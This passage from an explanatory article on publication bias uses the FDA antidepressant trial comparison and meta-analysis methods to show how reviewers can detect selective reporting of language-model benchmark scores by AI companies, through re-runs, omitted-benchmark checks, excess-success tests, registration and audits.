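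| Sources included | Average error rate | 95% confidence interval | Egger's line at a standard error of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers and company reports | 12.3% | 11.7–12.8% | 10.2% |
| Academic papers only | 20.0% | 16.8–23.2% | Cannot be estimated |
| Company reports only | 12.0% | 11.4–12.6% | Cannot be estimated |

Excluding the company sources gives the correct average here, because the example assumes that the academic papers are unbiased, but it makes the confidence interval much wider. If the papers had tested older models than the companies did, 20% would be the wrong error rate for the newer models. The exclusion also makes Egger's test impossible, because the remaining six studies all have the same precision.

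## Checks that compare reported results with a fuller record

Reviewers use funnel-plot tests to try to infer missing results from the published ones. If a fuller record exists, they can compare the published results with it directly, whether or not small studies are more biased than large ones. The best-known such comparison concerns antidepressants.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

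A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify the analysis in advance and submit the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article on each trial and, when they found none, asked the company.

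The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared with a positive finding presented as the main result, and three appeared as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 trials in journals (94%) looked positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

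The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients. The published results still formed a lopsided funnel plot, because a small trial needs a larger effect to reach statistical significance. *Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) found severe asymmetry that seemed to depend on significance. Its regression adjustment brought the journal average close to the FDA's. Slides by a partly overlapping group, *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009), report that this adjustment came closer than trim-and-fill did. The slides also reproduce the cautions that this was a single dataset and that the comparison assumed the FDA's data were unbiased.

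The form of the regression matters a great deal. Moreno and colleagues related each effect to its variance, the square of the standard error, whereas Egger's test uses the standard error itself. Other corrections of the journal results were less successful:

| Estimate | Average benefit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All trials, FDA data | 0.31 |
| Journal articles, uncorrected | 0.41 |
| Journal articles, trim-and-fill | 0.36 |
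| Journal articles, Egger's line at a standard error of zero | 0.13 |
| Journal articles, selection model using psychiatrists' guesses about publication | 0.35 |

Egger's line removed more than half of the real benefit. *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* describes the same problem in simulations, where the line is accurate when the true effect is zero but corrects too much when it is not. When a drug works, nearly all the large trials are significant, so selection hardly distorts them. The bias grows only among the smaller trials, so the reported effects follow a curve when plotted against the standard error, and a straight line fitted to them is too low at a standard error of zero. Using the variance instead of the standard error fits this curve better.

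Trim-and-fill also added eight trials to the FDA's own data, though this lowered the average only to 0.29. Egger's test found no significant asymmetry in the FDA data (p = 0.10).

*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) estimated the effect of each drug separately. None of the 12 funnel plots looked asymmetrical, probably because most drugs had only a few published trials. A regression on the standard error put all 12 drugs below their FDA estimates, averaging 0.16 instead of 0.31. A selection model came closer, averaging 0.34. Every fluoxetine trial had been published, but the regression still cut the drug's estimate from 0.27 to almost zero.

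The selection model succeeded partly because of its starting assumptions. Trinquart and colleagues guessed that the most precise trials had about an 80% chance of publication and the least precise about 40%, although publication depended mainly on a trial's result.

The antidepressant trials were also a favourable case for funnel plots, because the true effects varied little. Kicinski (2014), in *How does under-reporting of negative and inconclusive results affect the false-positive rate*, simulated meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect, making significant positive results four times as likely as others to be included. When the meta-analyses had 100 trials and the true effects varied widely, the average odds ratio was about 1.6 instead of 1. Egger's test flagged 13% of these meta-analyses, compared with 15% when there was no publication bias.

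The approach in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* can also separate two kinds of reporting bias in Turner and colleagues' figures. In the FDA's data, the average benefit was 0.31 across all trials and 0.37 across the published ones, a rise that comes from leaving out the unpublished trials. The further rise to 0.41 in the journal articles comes mainly from how the articles analysed and reported the results.

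A reviewer of language models could make the same two comparisons with independent tests. Tests on the benchmarks a company reported would show whether its scores are too good, and tests on other benchmarks would show whether it left out bad results.

### Paired re-runs

In a paired re-run, an independent tester runs the same model on the same benchmark as the company. The difference is

d = company's error rate − independent error rate

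so a negative d means that the company reported fewer mistakes. If the two results have independent errors, the standard error of d is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. This is usually too large when both runs use the same questions, because a model tends to fail on the same ones each time. With the results for each question, a reviewer can instead use

SE of d = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

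where b is the number of questions that the model got wrong only in the company's run, c is the number it got wrong only in the independent run, and n is the total.

Suppose a company reports 20 mistakes on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and an independent tester finds 28. If 14 of these mistakes occurred in both runs, then 6 occurred only in the company's run (b) and 14 only in the tester's (c). The difference is −4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Without the results for each question, the standard error would be 3.3 points. One pair like this proves little, but if 12 benchmarks of this size showed the same average difference, its standard error would be about 0.65 points, provided the sampling errors were independent across benchmarks. This method works even if the benchmarks are all the same size.

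A retest can reveal a difference from a reported result without explaining it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version and found about 10%. The first test had roughly 180 problems and the second had 290, which makes the gap about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used better surrounding software, more computing time or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one announced.

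Differences in set-up can be just as large when nobody has an obvious motive to exaggerate. For example, Meta reported an accuracy for Anthropic's Opus 5 on AutomationBench that was 23 points higher than Anthropic's own figure.

A tester can separate these causes by starting with the company's published prompt, tools, scoring rule and computing limit, then changing one setting at a time. If matching the settings closes the gap, the company's score was reproducible, though its settings may still have been unusually favourable. If a gap remains, it could come from undisclosed settings, a change in the model or a lucky run that the company chose to report.

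A company's reported error rates for rival models can serve as a control. If its table puts its own model's error rate 4 points below the independent figure, and its rivals' error rates 3 points below theirs, most of the gap probably comes from a general difference in testing. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 1 point in the company's favour. This works only if the company tested the rivals itself, in the same way as its own model, instead of copying their published scores.

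Even a perfect re-run on the same questions removes only part of the bias from picking the best result. Suppose a company picked the best of ten equally good variants on a 500-question benchmark, which lowers the reported error rate by about 2 points on average. If half the variance comes from which questions happen to suit each variant and half from variation between runs, a re-run removes only about 1 point of this bias. The tester needs new questions of the same kind to reveal the rest, because the chosen variant still benefits from the original ones.

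Paired re-runs also cover only the benchmarks that independent testers choose. These are often well known, so a company can expect someone to check its figures on them. The average gap on obscure benchmarks could therefore be larger.

### Benchmarks left out of a report

To check whether a company omitted its failures, someone has to test the model on benchmarks missing from the report, because re-running the reported ones can't reveal this. Higher error rates on the missing benchmarks wouldn't be enough evidence, since those benchmarks may be harder. A better measure is whether the model's lead over the same rival is smaller on the missing benchmarks than on the reported ones, with the same tester running both models on every benchmark.

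For example, a company reports results on eight benchmarks, and an independent tester runs those eight plus six that the company left out. In the tester's results, the model leads its rival by an average of 4 points on the reported benchmarks and trails by an average of 1 point on the omitted ones. If leads vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 5-point gap between these averages has a standard error of 5 × √(1/8 + 1/6), or 2.7 points. The p-value is about 0.09, so one release gives only weak evidence of selective reporting. Ten releases with the same average gap would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points if their results were independent.

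The tester should choose the missing benchmarks by a rule fixed in advance, such as every benchmark that the company reported for its previous model or that at least two rivals reported in the same month. Otherwise, a critic could pick the model's worst results as selectively as the company picked its best. A poor average on the missing benchmarks doesn't prove that the company meant to hide bad results, because it may have dropped a faulty test on which its model happened to do badly.

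When nobody has run the missing benchmarks, a reviewer can predict the scores from other results. One simple formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how quickly accuracy rises with ability. If C exceeds D by 1 unit and α is 2, the predicted accuracy is 88%. Scores from other models provide the values for the benchmark, and the new model's reported scores provide its ability.

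A prediction of a model's missing scores can show that a company left out benchmarks on which the model was likely to trail, for example because they resemble others on which it did badly. It can't reveal that the model did unexpectedly badly, because it assumes that the missing scores follow the same pattern as the rest. A tester has to measure some of the missing scores to find that out. If the measured accuracy is 80% instead of the predicted 88%, and similar shortfalls occur mainly on omitted benchmarks, selective reporting becomes more plausible. The ability estimate used for the prediction should also come from independent scores. Otherwise, a difference between the company's set-up and the tester's could produce the whole shortfall.

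A reviewer can also calculate the best and worst cases for the missing results. *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, the November 2026 review that counts reported improvements, has figures for this. It covers 2,289 studies of expert gating, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each input, and of related methods that choose among whole models or AI agents. Among studies that reported the effect on computation, 53% of those on methods that make a hard choice of components reported a reduction, compared with 43% of those on methods that blend several.

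But 19% of the hard-choice studies and 47% of the blending studies did not report the effect. The shares would fall to 43% and 22% if none of these studies had found a saving, and would be 62% and 69% if all of them had. Blending would then have the larger share, so the ranking depends on the missing results. Calculating these limits requires no assumption about why results are missing, but it does require the number missing, which readers of company reports usually don't know.

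Counts of this kind can't go into a funnel plot, so the review compared papers from named journals and conferences with preprints. Among the journal and conference papers, 78.8% reported better quality, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. After adjustment for year and type of method, the odds ratio was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). The review found no such difference for reported savings in computation or time.

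This pattern would arise if reviewers and editors favoured gains in quality, but also if better methods were more likely to be accepted. The comparison doesn't depend on study size, but it assumes that preprints are closer to a complete record. Researchers may never write up their failures, even as preprints. A similar comparison of company announcements with the same companies' technical reports would show which results the companies chose to promote, but not which they withheld from both.

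### Selection models and excess success

Some methods look for selection in the published results without an outside record. A selection model describes both the results before selection and the chance that each becomes public. If f(y) is the distribution of all results and w(y) is the chance of publishing a result y, the published results have the distribution

f(y)w(y) / ∫ f(y)w(y) dy

The analyst assumes forms for f and w, for example that f is a normal distribution and that w gives non-significant results a lower chance of publication, then finds the parameter values that best fit the published data.

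A selection model can work on benchmarks of equal size, but its result then depends heavily on the distribution it assumes. Suppose a company's leads over a rival follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and it publishes only the benchmarks on which it is ahead. The published leads average about 4 points and stop abruptly at zero. A selection model that assumes a normal distribution would correctly infer that the missing half are losses. But a language model that was ahead on every benchmark, often by a little and sometimes by a lot, could produce the same published figures with nothing missing.

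A test for excess success compares the number of significant results in a collection with the number its studies could be expected to produce. In the antidepressant articles, the average benefit was 0.41 and the median trial had 153 patients. If the true benefit is 0.41, a trial of that size has about a 72% chance of finding a significant benefit, so roughly 37 of the 51 published trials should have been positive. In fact, 48 were, and the probability of at least that many is below 1 in 10,000. If the true benefit is instead the FDA's figure of 0.31, the expected share of positive trials falls to 48%, close to the 51% that the FDA judged positive.

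This calculation would have revealed a problem without the FDA's files, even if the trials had all been the same size. It assumes that the results are independent and that the analyst has a reasonable estimate of the true effects. Statisticians can also use the FDA comparison to check new methods. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* uses the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials as examples of strong and weak selective reporting, respectively.

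Suppose a company publishes 12 comparisons of its language model with a rival. The average lead is 3 points, each lead has a standard error of 1.3 points, and all 12 are significant. If the true lead were 3 points on every benchmark, each comparison would have a 64% chance of being significant, so we would expect seven or eight significant results. The probability of 12 out of 12 is about 0.4%. If the average lead were 6 points, we would expect almost every comparison to be significant, so the test would not flag 12 out of 12, even if the company had published only the subjects in which its model was far ahead.

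Companies may also care more about taking first place than about statistical significance. A company that keeps trying prompts or variants until its model overtakes a rival would produce many scores just above the rival's. A reviewer could count how many of the results within 1 point of the leading rival's score are above it. Without selection, narrow wins and narrow losses should be about equally common, and the probability of 16 or more wins in 20 such results would be 0.6%.

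The test assumes that true leads are spread smoothly around zero, with about as many just below as just above. A new model that is generally better breaks this assumption slightly. If its leads average 3 points with a standard deviation of 3, about 58% of the narrow results would be wins even if no results were withheld, and the probability of 16 or more wins would rise to 3.5%. A narrower range reduces this problem but leaves fewer results. It also excludes the smallest benchmarks, such as AIME 2025, where one question is worth 3.3 points in a single run.

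Bunching above a rival's score can also have an innocent cause. A company might delay a release and keep improving its model until it is better than the rival's. Testing the model on new questions would help distinguish real improvement from selective reporting.

### Registration and audits

The FDA comparison was possible because the FDA had a list of trials and their planned analyses before anyone knew the results. An equivalent for language models would be a public, dated plan that names the model version, benchmarks, rival models, prompts, tools, computing limit and number of attempts. The company would then have to report a result for every item in the plan or explain why it was missing.

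Registration alone would be easy to evade. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret and register afterwards because it involves hospitals and patients, but a company can run a benchmark on its own computers in a few hours and register the plan after seeing the score. Outside researchers can avoid this problem by registering their methods before a model is released, as the title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests, but a developer has access to its model long before then.

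Two outside checks could make registration more credible. The owners of a benchmark could keep its questions secret and run every test themselves, which would give them a complete count of attempts. Or an auditor could compare the registered plan and the published results with the company's computing logs. The auditor would need access to all the logs, because if a company ran 12 benchmarks and accurately reported only the best nine, checking the published scores would not reveal the other three.

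Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting can improve substantially and still be incomplete. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a 2022 update of the original comparison, found that among trials the FDA had not judged positive, the share with journal articles that agreed with the FDA rose from 11% for older drugs to 47% for four newer ones. Several causes besides trial registration may have contributed to the rise. For vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, journal articles still reported a benefit of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data.

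Published articles can also misrepresent a trial's results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, 52 of which had negative or questionable results. Journals published 25 of those 52, but ten of the articles reported the result as positive, and five more concluded in their abstracts that the treatment worked.

Current rules for AI developers require less than the FDA's. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods and results for regulators. The required documents do not include a record of every evaluation run, and developers do not have to publish them. A commitment to outside audits would fill the gap only if it required the auditors to look for unreported tests.

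A workable rule could require companies to report full results for each model version considered for release. For each benchmark, it could also require the number of variants tested and how closely their scores were correlated. Readers could use those two figures to estimate how much of a reported score was luck, even if the company kept the other variants' scores private. A list of every run might not be very useful, since developers test many intermediate versions of a model during training.
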